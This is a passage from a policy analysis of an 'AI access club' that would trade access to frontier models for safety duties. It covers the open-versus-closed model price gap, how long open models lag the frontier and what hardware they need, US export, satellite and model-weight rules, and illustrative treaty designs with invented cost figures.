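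Closed Chinese models can also improve a state's outside option, even while open ones are available. If a developer sells API access to a model before publishing its weights, customers get the model sooner, and a flagship that is never published may be better than anything a state can download. In those cases, the lag measured from open weights overstates the lag for a state willing to buy access from China.

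The November chip rule may limit this alternative. It applies to overseas data centres that provide computing power to Chinese companies, but exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online retailers use. The exemption suggests that the rule otherwise covers running models for customers as well as training them. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can become subject to the rule if a data centre starts using them for a purpose it covers. A Chinese developer could still serve foreign customers from data centres in China, but this would use scarce chips that it needs to train its next model.

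## What frontier access still offers that open weights do not

Businesses still spend most of their AI model budgets on closed models, even though open-weight ones are cheaper. They are paying partly for a few months' lead in capability and partly for things that benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability, support and ready-made tools. A state weighing a club's offer of frontier access against free open weights would face the same choice, and it would also need to obtain the chips to run the open weights.

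### What buyers pay

Much of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one account. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models accounted for about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2025 and 96 percent of its revenue. That summer, customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, although open models scored about 90 percent as high on leading benchmarks.

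A year later, open-weight models accounted for about 60 percent of weekly tokens on OpenRouter but 26 percent of spending, according to *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* by Walker (2026), the company's head of insights. Their share of tokens grew faster at Vercel, which runs a similar service. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* shows it rising from 7 percent at the end of 2025 to more than 71 percent in September 2026. It passed half in August, according to Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

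| Service and period | Open models' share of tokens | Closed models' share of spending | Price of a closed token relative to an open one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, mid-2025 | 20% | 96% | About 6 to 8 times |
| OpenRouter, autumn 2026 | 60% | 74% | About 4 times |
| Vercel, September 2026 | 71% | 77% | About 8 times |

The 2026 price ratios come from comparing shares of spending with shares of tokens. On OpenRouter, for example, 74 percent of the spending bought 40 percent of the tokens. Neither service represents the whole market. OpenRouter handled about 1 percent of it in 2025 and attracts customers who like to switch models, so open models probably have a smaller share elsewhere.

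These averages also mix large models with small ones. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared models of equal measured intelligence and still found open ones about 90 percent cheaper. The discount is smaller at the top of the market, where Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model cost 60 percent as much as the leading closed model. This may be because the largest open models are expensive to run and fewer companies can compete to host them.

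### How a short lead can justify a high price

A buyer may pay more than three times as much for a closed model that is only slightly more useful than an open one. Suppose a coding job costs $3 with an open model and $10 with a closed one, and a programmer's time costs $1 a minute. The closed model is worth the extra $7 if it saves the programmer more than seven minutes of corrections. If the finished job is worth $200 to the employer, the extra $7 is only 3.5 percent of that value.

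High spending on closed models suggests that many buyers value a short lead, but it doesn't show that the lead accounts for half of AI's value to them, which is the share the premium formula gives for a four-month lag. A state might also pay a high price for frontier access but refuse to change its laws for it.

Buyers also differ in how much they need the lead. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes an economic model in which low-value users move to cheap open models and high-value users keep paying for premium ones. OpenRouter's customers seem to behave this way. Walker reports that much of their routine work, such as sorting documents and extracting data, has moved to models that cost a fraction of the frontier price.

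Firms have responded to falling prices by moving to better models, not just by spending less on the same quality. A later version of Demirer and colleagues' study, quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, found that firms upgraded to more capable models during 2025. The median intelligence score, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44.

### Other reasons to pay for a closed model

Buyers often pay more for closed models that score lower on benchmarks than open ones. In summer 2025, Alibaba's open Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while GPT-4.1 cost $2.00. GPT-4.1 still got far more use. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter's customers could have saved 57 to 80 percent of their spending by switching to cheaper open models with higher scores. More than half of the revenue must therefore have gone to closed models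 that did not lead on the benchmarks used.

One explanation is that the benchmarks miss differences that customers notice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but that they still prefer Fable for daily work because of both the model and the products built around it, such as Claude Code. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* also argues that public benchmarks miss many of the frontier models' most impressive improvements.

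Mozilla lists two tests on which closed models led open-weight models by a wide margin. Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 63 percent of comparisons. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent at finding several facts in a million-token text, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41 percent. A ministry that needs AI to search long case files might care more about the second result than about the overall index.

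Habit and integration also keep customers with closed models. A company that has spent months adapting its prompts and software to one model has to redo some of that work to switch. Nagle and Yue add that an established supplier gives customers someone to hold responsible when things go wrong, and that managers rarely get blamed for choosing a famous brand. Mozilla's survey of developers suggests that practical obstacles matter more than quality. In the survey, 27 percent of respondents named the cost of computing as a difficulty with open models, 24 percent named maintenance, and only 17 percent named poor performance.

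Some buyers distrust Chinese suppliers, partly because of a misunderstanding. Nagle and Yue met organisations that feared foreign agents could intercept their questions even if they ran the model on their own machines. Running the model locally prevents that, though it doesn't reveal what the developer trained the model to do. Customers can also use a Chinese model through a host outside China. According to Walker, American companies serve 44 percent of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers use on Chinese-built models.

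The rapid shift since 2025 suggests that habit and distrust are not lasting barriers for routine work. Chinese models accounted for about two thirds of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter. But closed developers have kept most of the revenue even among customers who can switch easily, which is better evidence that their models offer something extra.

For a club that controls access to a closed frontier model, integration matters mostly after a state has joined. A ministry that has built nothing on the model gains little from other customers' reliance on it. Once the ministry has built its tax system around the model, expulsion would mean losing the model's advantage over open weights and paying to rebuild the system. This strengthens the threat of expulsion, but a state that foresees it may be more reluctant to join.

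### The chips needed to run open weights

Anyone can download an open model's weights, but running them well requires enough fast memory to hold them all. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte (8 bits) each. Storing them at 4 bits each takes 1.4 terabytes, but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. The model also needs memory for each conversation, and longer conversations need more.

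Many large models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. This reduces the computation needed but not the memory, because the next token may need different parameters. The table below shows what different models require on servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters.

| Model | Memory for the weights | Servers per copy | Copies that fit on 12 servers |
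|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 8 bits | 2.8 terabytes | 5 | 2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 bits | 1.4 terabytes | 3 | 4 |
| Ergo, 8 bits | 1.1 terabytes | 2 | 6 |
| Ergo, 4 bits | 0.55 terabytes | 1 | 12 |

These are minimums, and long conversations or many simultaneous users would need more. Still, a state with 96 such chips could run the best open model for a limited number of officials. Renting the three servers needed for a single compressed copy would cost about $420,000 a year at $2 per chip per hour, which most governments could afford. Serving a whole civil service, or running thousands of AI agents at once, would cost far more.

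A state with one server can't run Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Ergo is the best model it can run, it faces the same longer lag as a state that refuses Chinese weights, and its premium rises from 41 to 64 percent.

The lag is even longer on less hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Its list of research on open models showed no update to that finding by late November 2026. If the relationship still holds, a ministry with a good desktop computer can now run a model about as capable as the best ones of late 2025. That is probably enough to translate letters and summarise reports. For work whose value grows with the time horizon, a twelve-month lag implies a premium of 88 percent if horizons double every four months, and 70 percent if they double every seven.

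A state without chips can rent an open model from a hosting company, as many businesses do, so computing power is a weaker source of leverage than the memory figures suggest. A state that loses one host can usually find another, since the number of model and host combinations on OpenRouter grew from about 330 at the start of 2026 to 1,342. But American companies serve a large share of the Chinese models, and Washington could in principle order them to refuse certain governments. A state that relies on such a host could therefore lose access even though the weights are free.

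A club's API would come with the computing power to run the model, which makes the offer more valuable to states with little hardware. But a competitor with spare chips, such as a cloud company, could match that part of the offer by renting out an open model.

### Models still inside the laboratory

The usual estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier leave out models that customers can't yet use, and Raschka notes that companies may have privately reached the same scores earlier.

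Developers can have a finished model for months before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release in March 2023. They assume that training of Anthropic's Mythos ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the public release of Fable 5. Selected organisations had access to Mythos Preview from April. Developers spend part of such delays on safety tests and further training, so these figures don't measure how long staff used the finished models.

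If open models trail released models by three months and developers keep new models private for 114 days before release, open models trail the best internal model by almost seven months. With a four-month doubling time, the longer lag raises the premium from 41 to 69 percent. A state would get this larger premium only if the club shared models before release, and developers often hold models back because they are not sure the models are safe to share.

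AI companies have recently reported discoveries made with unreleased models. In October 2026, OpenAI published more than 300 mathematical results that it attributed to an internal model, and The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reports that some leading cryptographers feared where such advances could lead. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic found these results using unreleased Claude models, according to the statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026).

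One paper describes a quantum algorithm that could attack the mathematical problems behind two encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It beats earlier methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses, and Anthropic found no way to turn it into a practical attack. Martin (2026) notes in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three papers support the security of lattice-based encryption.

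The warnings that followed on 2 and 3 December are harder to interpret. The NSA announced that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others then urged organisations to move to post-quantum encryption as soon as possible. But bdnews24's *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) reports that the NSA said in a second statement that it had found no "immediate and widespread threat".

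Neither the agencies nor the companies said which models were involved. According to HeadTopics' *Tech Companies and NSA Warn of Urgent Encryption Threat*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that his company had been briefed and said that Anthropic's papers and the agencies' warning concerned different issues. The November papers came from unreleased models. The discoveries behind the December warnings plausibly did too, but this is a guess.

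Anthropic had shared its drafts with the US government and a group of outside cryptographers before publication. A club could offer members similar early notice without giving them the model. The value of that notice would depend on how quickly members could act. The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency wants organisations to complete early migration to the new encryption by January 2031. A two-week head start would make little difference to a project that takes years. It could be worth much more to an intelligence service that had already collected encrypted messages and learned from the early notice how to read them.

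Other governments have noticed that possibility. In *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), Xinhua asks how the world can keep AI from becoming a secret weapon that some states use to break others' codes. A state with that fear might want to join a club for protection, or might spend more on its own models.

### Whether early use compounds a lead

A developer can use its unreleased models to write code, design experiments and check results for the next model. If that model arrives sooner and speeds up research again, a short lead could grow. METR's estimate that AI use accounted for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic supports the idea that AI can speed up this work. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* quotes the computer scientist Nadim Kobeissi as saying the lattice result "seems to have been entirely discovered by prompting Claude". Producing original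 mathematics is different from building better AI, but both require a model to do more than repeat known solutions.

Whether the lead grows depends on how much open developers speed up too. Suppose a closed developer is four months ahead and AI then doubles its pace, so it makes two months of progress at the old rate every month. If open developers reach only 1.8 times the old pace, they fall behind by another 0.2 months of old-rate progress each month. The table shows the result after a year, assuming that time horizons doubled every four months at the old rate.

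| Open developers' new pace | Gap in months of old-rate progress | Lag in calendar months | Access premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 1.6 | 0.8 | 24% |
| 2 times | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 1.8 times | 6.4 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 1.5 times | 10 | 5 | 82% |

A closed developer's capability lead can compound even while the calendar lag shrinks. When open developers reach 1.8 times the old pace, the lag falls from four months to 3.2, even though the premium rises from 50 to 67 percent. The lag falls because the closed developer now covers the same distance in less time.

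Open models are catching up sooner, which seems to count against compounding, but progress at the frontier could still be getting faster. Cloutier and colleagues find that in each new era of AI, open models have taken about half as long to catch up as in the one before. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which many experts treat as the start of the current era of AI agents.

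The capability gap is a better test, and it hasn't clearly grown. Epoch AI's average rose by about a point between its 2025 and 2026 estimates, well within the margin of error. But METR's review ran until October 2026, so the effects of the latest acceleration may not have appeared yet. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute warned the prime minister in early December about the growing use of AI to automate AI research.

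Limited computing power could keep a lead from compounding, because a model that designs twice as many experiments doesn't double the chips available to run them. Safety concerns can also slow the leader. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has announced a delay of six weeks or more in training its next top model. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that OpenAI's chief research officer told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Meanwhile, open developers can work with released models that are only a few months older than the leader's.

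Compounding is therefore plausible, but the public evidence is too limited to show how strong it is. Most of the direct benefit would go to the AI companies. A member state would gain from better models later and from any research its own scientists finished first. If a university in a member state used frontier access to find a drug four months before its rivals, the university could keep the patent after open models caught up. These gains are a reason to join, but the club can't take them back from a state that later breaks the rules.

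### What open weights offer and a club cannot

Some users value open models for reasons unrelated to frontier capability. Mozilla's report describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that is building speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that provided them. In East Africa, farmers can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on the handset. Both uses need a model that local people can adapt and run where they are, but it doesn't have to be capable of a two-day programming job.

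A hospital can fine-tune an open model on patient records without sending them to a foreign company. Mozilla notes that closed services often come with promises to delete the data they receive and with certified compliance with health privacy rules, but the hospital still has to trust the supplier to keep those promises. A ministry of defence is unlikely to place that trust in a government it regards as a rival.

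In *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, the insurance firm Armilla calls protection against losing access an "exit right". Its value depends on how likely the supplier is to end the service and how much damage that would do. Suppose club access is worth 100 units a month to a state and the best open model is worth 59, so the premium is 41. If the club cut it off, the state would also lose 600 units while it rebuilt its systems around another model. A 10 percent chance of this each year is an expected loss of 5 units a month, which reduces the premium to 36. A 50 percent chance is an expected loss of 25 units a month, which reduces it to 16. A state with net obligations of 30 units a month would accept the offer from a supplier with the 10 percent risk and reject it from one with the 50 percent risk.

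Open weights give a state only a limited exit right, because a downloaded model keeps working but doesn't improve. If the frontier doubles in value every four months, a model that offers 59 percent of frontier value today will offer about 7 percent a year from now. The state can download better models only if some developer keeps publishing them. A club promises the state a stream of better models, though the state might lose access to them.

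States can also use both open and closed models, as half of the developers in Mozilla's survey did. A member could send difficult but harmless questions to the club's model, keep secret documents on its own servers, and have an open model ready in case the club cut it off. If this preparation reduced the damage of being cut off from 600 units to 100, the expected loss would be only about 4 units a month, even at a 50 percent yearly risk. The wary state's premium would rise from 16 to 37, before counting the cost of the backup, and it could reasonably join. But the state would also have less to lose from expulsion, so the club would find it harder to make it keep its promises.

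## Designing access conditions when substitutes arrive within months

A member that can fall back on an open model loses little by leaving a club. The club therefore has to decide which duties it can require in return for access, and what happens to those duties when a substitute appears. American regulators have already written rules on exported goods, satellite images and AI model weights that deal with restrictions that lose their purpose once buyers can get the same thing elsewhere.

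### Foreign availability in export law

The United States requires licences to export many goods, software and technologies for reasons of national security. An exporter who believes foreign rivals already sell the same thing can ask the Commerce Department to lift the requirement. *Part 768*, from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sets four tests. The item must be available in fact to the country concerned, come from a source outside the United States, be comparable in quality to the American item, and exist in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. Comparable quality covers function, technological approach, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the reason for the control.

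Once the department starts an assessment, it has four months to decide and five to publish the result. If the item passes, the department removes the licence requirement unless the President overrides the finding on national security grounds. An override lasts six months, during which the government must negotiate with the supplying countries to cut off the supply. The President can extend it by up to 12 months if the talks are progressing. If the talks fail, the licence requirement ends. If they succeed, the countries that agreed can buy the American item without a licence.

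That reward for suppliers works like a small access club. The rules also protect suppliers that restrict sales together. An item normally doesn't count as available to a friendly country if that country can get it only under a licence from a government that cooperates with American controls.

The procedure seems to be rarely used today. Its list of "controlled countries" still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, NATO members since 2004, and some decisions need review by COCOM, a Cold War export-control body that no longer exists. It would also be too slow for AI. With a four-month lag, open developers would match the newest closed model before the department published a decision on an older one. A full override could keep the older model under control for up to 23 months after the assessment began. If time horizons double every four months, the frontier horizon would then be more than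 50 times as long as it was at the start of the assessment.

### Satellite images that others already sell

The Commerce Department also licenses private American satellites that photograph the Earth, and it can limit what they collect and sell. Under eCFR's *Part 960—Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the department sorts each new system into one of three tiers based on who else supplies comparable data.

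| Tier | Who already supplies comparable data | Conditions beyond the standard ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A source without a US licence, such as a foreign company | None |
| 2 | Only companies with US licences | The government can temporarily restrict collection or distribution, and the operator needs the owner's consent to take detailed images of another satellite |
| 3 | Nobody | The Tier 2 conditions, plus any temporary ones written for that system |

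Data count as comparable if they are a market substitute, which depends on resolution, wavelength range, how often the satellite returns to the same place, and other features. National Law Review's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) Amends Licensing of Private Remote Sensing* explains that Tier 1 rules are lenient because restrictions on American companies would do less for national security if foreign companies could produce the same images without such limits.

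The Departments of Defense and State can ask for temporary conditions on a Tier 3 system. These last up to a year from when officials can first evaluate the system's data, and the Commerce Department can extend them twice, by up to a year each time. After three years, they end unless the Secretary of Defense or State personally asks for more time. When foreign competitors catch up, Commerce moves the system to a lower tier and the temporary conditions no longer apply.

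The Commerce Department is supposed to write the least restrictive conditions it can and to consider whether the risk is "specific and compelling". But it must accept the Defense and State Departments' findings on these points unless it escalates the dispute, so the time limit probably restrains officials more than these requirements do.

One condition, which applies in every tier, has its own moving threshold. Operators can't distribute images of Israel that are sharper than the resolution the department most recently listed as commercially available. As commercially available images improve, American companies can sell sharper ones without a change to the rule.

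These rules were still in force in August 2026. A club could copy their structure by keeping its strictest conditions for capabilities that nobody else offers and setting a date when those conditions expire. The conditions would need to expire sooner than three years, which is nine times a four-month lag. The rules also bind the seller, so they show how to retire a restriction but not whether a buyer would accept duties in exchange for access.

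### The control on model weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that came closer to an AI access club. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) tightened controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of the most capable closed models, under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. Hogan Lovells describes the new control as a worldwide licence requirement for closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, officials considered training computation a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

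The control did not cover published weights. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that it also excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open model, so the threshold would rise as developers released larger open models. If the most advanced open model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a company could export a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 without a licence, but not one trained with 4 × 10^26.

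A company that built on an open model could add some training of its own before the control applied. The allowance was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the computation used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. In this example, the allowance would be 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

A threshold based on computation can be a poor measure of a substitute's value. If an open developer used better methods or distillation to match a closed model with a tenth of the computation, the threshold would not change, and the closed model would stay controlled despite having a free substitute. A large but poorly trained open model would instead release better closed models from the control. The satellite rules avoid this problem by comparing the products, though such comparisons are easier to dispute.

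The chip provisions attached conditions to access. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), companies from listed allied countries could receive controlled weights without an individual licence if they stored them securely. A data-centre operator from most other countries could apply to become a "validated end user" and import advanced chips if its government had an arrangement with the US government. The operator had to report its chips twice a year, keep records for five years, admit auditors, and get permission before training models above the threshold. It could lose its status if it broke these conditions or if either government ended the arrangement.

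The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. But the Commerce Department later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that it had only begun the rescission and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. Pillsbury reports that the GAO considered the department's instruction not to enforce the rule to be itself a rule, which Congress could review.

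The department sent the White House a final rule on the subject in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In the middle of the year, Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that the department had still not formally rescinded the framework. Holland & Knight reported that the November chip rule removed the control on weights.

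Nobody knows whether the moving threshold would have worked, because no exporter had to comply with it. But the episode shows why a state might distrust an access offer. A government that changed its laws in January 2025 to qualify for chips would have learned within four months that Washington planned to rescind the rule and would not enforce it, for reasons unrelated to that government's conduct.

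### Four ways to offer access

A club could offer each new model on renewable terms, give members a fixed period of early access for defence, or bundle access with computing capacity. It could also require members, under any of these arrangements, not to leak or publish what they receive.

| Design | What the member receives | Duty it could support | Cost of withdrawal to the member | Main way it fails |
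|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable access | Each new model through an API | Reporting, testing and audits | The premium, from the next month on | The lag shrinks, or outsiders can buy the same model |
| Early access for defence | Several weeks or months to find and repair flaws | Duties completed in advance | The next early-access period, but not past repairs | Repairs reach users too late |
| Access with computing | Models and the capacity to run them | Inspections and limits on training | The premium and the capacity | A rival supplies chips, or the member keeps them |
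| No leaking or publishing | A longer lead over outsiders | Security and screening of users | Its remaining access | Leaks are hard to trace, and outsiders keep publishing |

In the calculations that follow, frontier access is worth 100 units a month, and the lag and the doubling time are both four months. The best open model is therefore worth 50 units a month, which leaves a premium of 50.

Under renewable access, the club would grant access for a short term, such as three months, and renew it if the member's compliance record was up to date. This suits ongoing duties, because the club always has a newer model to withhold.

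But the 50-unit premium exists only if outsiders can't buy the same model, and American companies already sell most of their models in most countries. If members received each model two months before it went on general sale, a state outside the club could buy a closed model that was two months old, and the premium would fall to 29 units. To offer the full 50, the companies would have to turn away paying customers in every state that refused the terms.

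The club also has to check compliance more often than the diffusion rule required. Suppose a member's net obligations cost 30 units a month, and it stops complying just after filing a six-monthly report. It saves 180 units before the next report is due. If expulsion then costs it a net 20 units a month, the club would have to exclude it for more than nine months to make cheating unprofitable. With reports every two months, just over three months would be enough.

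Existing cyber programmes give defenders early access so that they can repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. If a ministry uses this access to close 40 serious flaws, each of which would have caused an expected loss of 5 units, the access is worth 200 units, however good open models later become.

The club can't take back the repairs, so it should require the member to do things that are finished before the period begins and can't easily be undone. The member might give inspectors a full register of its large data centres, or set up an office to receive incident reports. A promise to keep a law in force for ten years would be a poor condition, because the member could repeal the law once the repairs were done.

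The main weakness of this arrangement is that members may install patches slowly. As Epoch AI's Firefox test showed, publishing a patch can expose anyone who installs it late. Members would have to commit to installing patches quickly, which would also be in their own interest. A government could also misuse its access, because a model that can find flaws in that government's power grid can find them in a neighbour's. Providing access through an API lets the club monitor for misuse, but some governments will not want a foreign company to see where their systems are weak.

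Computing capacity keeps its value when open models improve, because it can't be downloaded as a model can. Access that includes capacity could therefore carry more demanding conditions, such as letting inspectors into data centres or limiting large training runs.

The club should rent computing capacity to members instead of giving them chips. In an earlier example, an open model was worth 50 units to a state with enough chips but only 25 to a state without them, so theaccess premium for the second state was 75. If the club gives that state chips to keep, the state can run the open model properly after leaving, and the premium falls to 50. A ban on training is also harder to verify when members own the chips, because many chips that run a model can also train one.

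The diffusion rule dealt with part of this problem by limiting concentration. Certain validated operators from allied countries could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside that group of countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. Such limits preserve the suppliers' leverage but reduce how much computing power they can offer. A state that wants a large AI industry may prefer a Chinese supplier with older chips and no such limits.

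Duties not to leak or publish protect the premium that all members share, but they also bring back the free-rider problem the club was meant to solve. Suppose one of thirty members lets its leading AI company publish a model that cuts the lag from four months to three. Each member loses about 9.5 units of premium a month, or 285 across the club. If publishing brings that member 15 units a month in new business, it still gains overall unless the club punishes it.

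A published model is easy to notice, so the club could expel that state. Distillation through a member's accounts is much harder to trace. The diffusion rule's security conditions required extra protection for any connection fast enough to extract a model's weights within six months. For a model of 2.8 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8 bits, that is about 180 kilobytes a second. But 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each, enough to repeat DeepSeek's training of its smaller models, take up only about 16 gigabytes, which a distiller could copy at that speed in little more than a day. A duty not to leak would therefore also have to cover who uses the model, what they use it for, and the anti-distillation measures that companies already take.

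A duty not to publish would go further than the American rule, which explicitly allowed validated operators to publish weights. For France, it could mean asking Mistral to give up much of its business. The club could reduce that loss without shortening the lag by letting members publish any model no better than the best open model already available. That threshold would rise as open models improved.

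Nonmembers could still publish better models. Under the foreign-availability rules, Washington would negotiate with the supplying government, which would usually be China's. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Given that public position, his government is unlikely to stop Chinese companies from publishing models to preserve an American-led club's leverage.

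### A cheap duty and a costly one

Suppose a club with a four-month lag wants a treaty with a state that has a small national programme for training language models. The programme's best model trails the frontier by eight months, so it is worth 25 units a month, which is less than a free open model is worth. The state runs the programme anyway because it wants local expertise, models in its own languages and some independence from foreign suppliers.

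The club could ask the state to report serious AI incidents, which requires a law, a small office and some cooperation from companies. The net cost to the state is 5 units a month, after counting its own gain in safety. Or the club could ask the state to pause the training programme, at a net cost of 40 units a month. The table also shows a version of the pause in which the club provides rented computing capacity worth 20 units a month more than the state's next best source. All the figures are invented and stay constant over time.

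| | Incident reporting | Pausing training | Pausing training, with computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net cost of the duty, per month | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| What the state gains by joining, per month | 45 | 10 | 30 |
| Shortest lag at which joining pays | 9 days | 2.9 months | 1.3 months |
| Exclusion needed to deter six months of hidden cheating | About 3 weeks | 24 months | 8 months |

Incident reporting is worthwhile for the state at every lag that researchers measured in 2026. Whether joining the pause is worthwhile depends on which estimate is right. The state would gain about 1 unit a month at the 93-day lag that Raschka measured on 3 December, but would lose more than 9 units a month at the 64-day lag he measured when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

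The pause is also harder to enforce. If the state secretly continued training for six months, it would save 240 units, while expulsion would make it lose a net 10 units a month. The club would have to exclude it for two years to offset the savings, and the threat would fail if the lag fell below 2.9 months during that time. Inspectors who could detect a large training run within a month would reduce the necessary exclusion to four months. A pause therefore needs either fast inspection or an incentive besides model access.

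A paused programme takes time to rebuild, because its engineers find other jobs and its equipment ages. Suppose restarting it takes a year, and the state loses the programme's value of 40 units a month during that time, or 480 units in total. Once the pause has begun, the prospect of this loss would keep the state in the club if the lag fell temporarily. Even with a lag of 64 days, the state would need more than four years to recover the 480 units by leaving.

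The state can foresee this before it signs. If it thinks the club has a 25 percent chance each year of cutting it off without cause, the expected loss from restarting is 10 units a month, which cancels its gain from joining. The collapse of the diffusion rule makes this fear reasonable. The club could reassure the state by depositing money with a third party, payable if the club withdrew access while the state was complying.

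The club might achieve most of what it wants with a narrower duty that lets the state train small models and bans only training runs above a compute threshold, much as the diffusion rule did for validated operators. If that reduced the net burden from 40 units to 15, the state would benefit from joining at any lag above about four weeks. Whether the limit still improved safety would depend on how much more capable a dangerous model could become with computation below the threshold.

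The treaty should reduce duties gradually as the lag shrinks, so that their cost never falls faster than the premium. Tiers like those in the satellite rules, with a pause while the lag is long and only incident reporting once it falls below three months, would reward members for helping open models catch up. At a four-month lag, the state gains 10 units a month under the pause. Just below three months, its premium is 40 and its duties cost only 5, so it gains 35. Every member in this position would therefore benefit from a leak.

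The parties would also have to agree in advance on how to measure the lag. Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 2.2 to 8 months, and a member that wanted lighter duties would choose the lower figure. The treaty could name an evaluator and a set of private tests, and specify whether ties count as matches.

### Whether the link can last

Sceptics can argue that linking access to safety is futile because every capability eventually spreads. Fedasiuk does not discuss access clubs, but his view that action against distillers would only slow Chinese progress supports them. He adds that limiting American industry to models nobody could distil would protect two or three leading companies at the expense of every other developer. The rules on foreign availability and satellite images rest on a similar premise, that a restriction has little purpose once others sell a substitute. A state that dislikes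 the club's terms might therefore do best to wait for a substitute.

A state can wait for an open model instead of joining the club if it needs only a fixed capability. A ministry that wants good translation, for example, only has to wait until an open model translates well enough, and then the club has nothing more to offer it. But a state that benefits from every improvement would have to keep waiting, because the frontier keeps moving. It would join to get the models that haven't yet spread, so tying access to membership can still work even though each model eventually spreads.

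Defenders of linkage also argue that the moving frontier makes the bargain durable, since the club always has something new to offer. This is true only if the lag stays long enough throughout the treaty, not just on average. Suppose open developers release nine leading models over three years, and each has a 10 percent chance of pushing the lag below the 2.9 months that the training pause requires. The state then has a 61 percent chance of having reason to leave at least once. Incident reporting requires a lag of only nine days. If each release has a 1 percent chance of pushing the lag below that, the chance of the state having reason to leave falls to 9 percent.

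A safety pause at the frontier would also shorten the lag. If every leading developer delayed training by six weeks, the minimum delay Anthropic has announced for its next top model, and open developers carried on, a four-month lag would shrink to about two and a half months. The premium would fall to 35 units, less than the 40 the state gives up by pausing its own training, so the state would have a reason to resume.

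A notice period could keep a treaty in force through such a dip. The presidential override in the foreign-availability rules keeps a control in place for six months after officials have found a substitute, while diplomats try to eliminate the substitute. A club could likewise require members to keep their commitments for six months after an open model catches up, which would give the club's developers time to regain a lead. States would accept this more readily for a light duty than for a burdensome one. Six months of incident reporting without any premium would leave the state 30 units worse off, while six months of the pause would leave it 240 units worse off.

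The sceptics' objection is therefore weak where duties are light, because the frontier keeps moving. For a duty as demanding as a training pause, the evidence on how far open models lag is too mixed for the club to rely on model access alone. It would also need to offer computing capacity or another benefit that open developers can't publish.

### Open models without the club's safeguards

When an open model catches up, the club loses its leverage, and people can use the open model without following the club's rules or keeping the developer's safeguards. The 2025 framework controlled weights partly because AI could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks. But the control did not cover published weights, so an open model with the same abilities would have posed the same danger without needing a licence.

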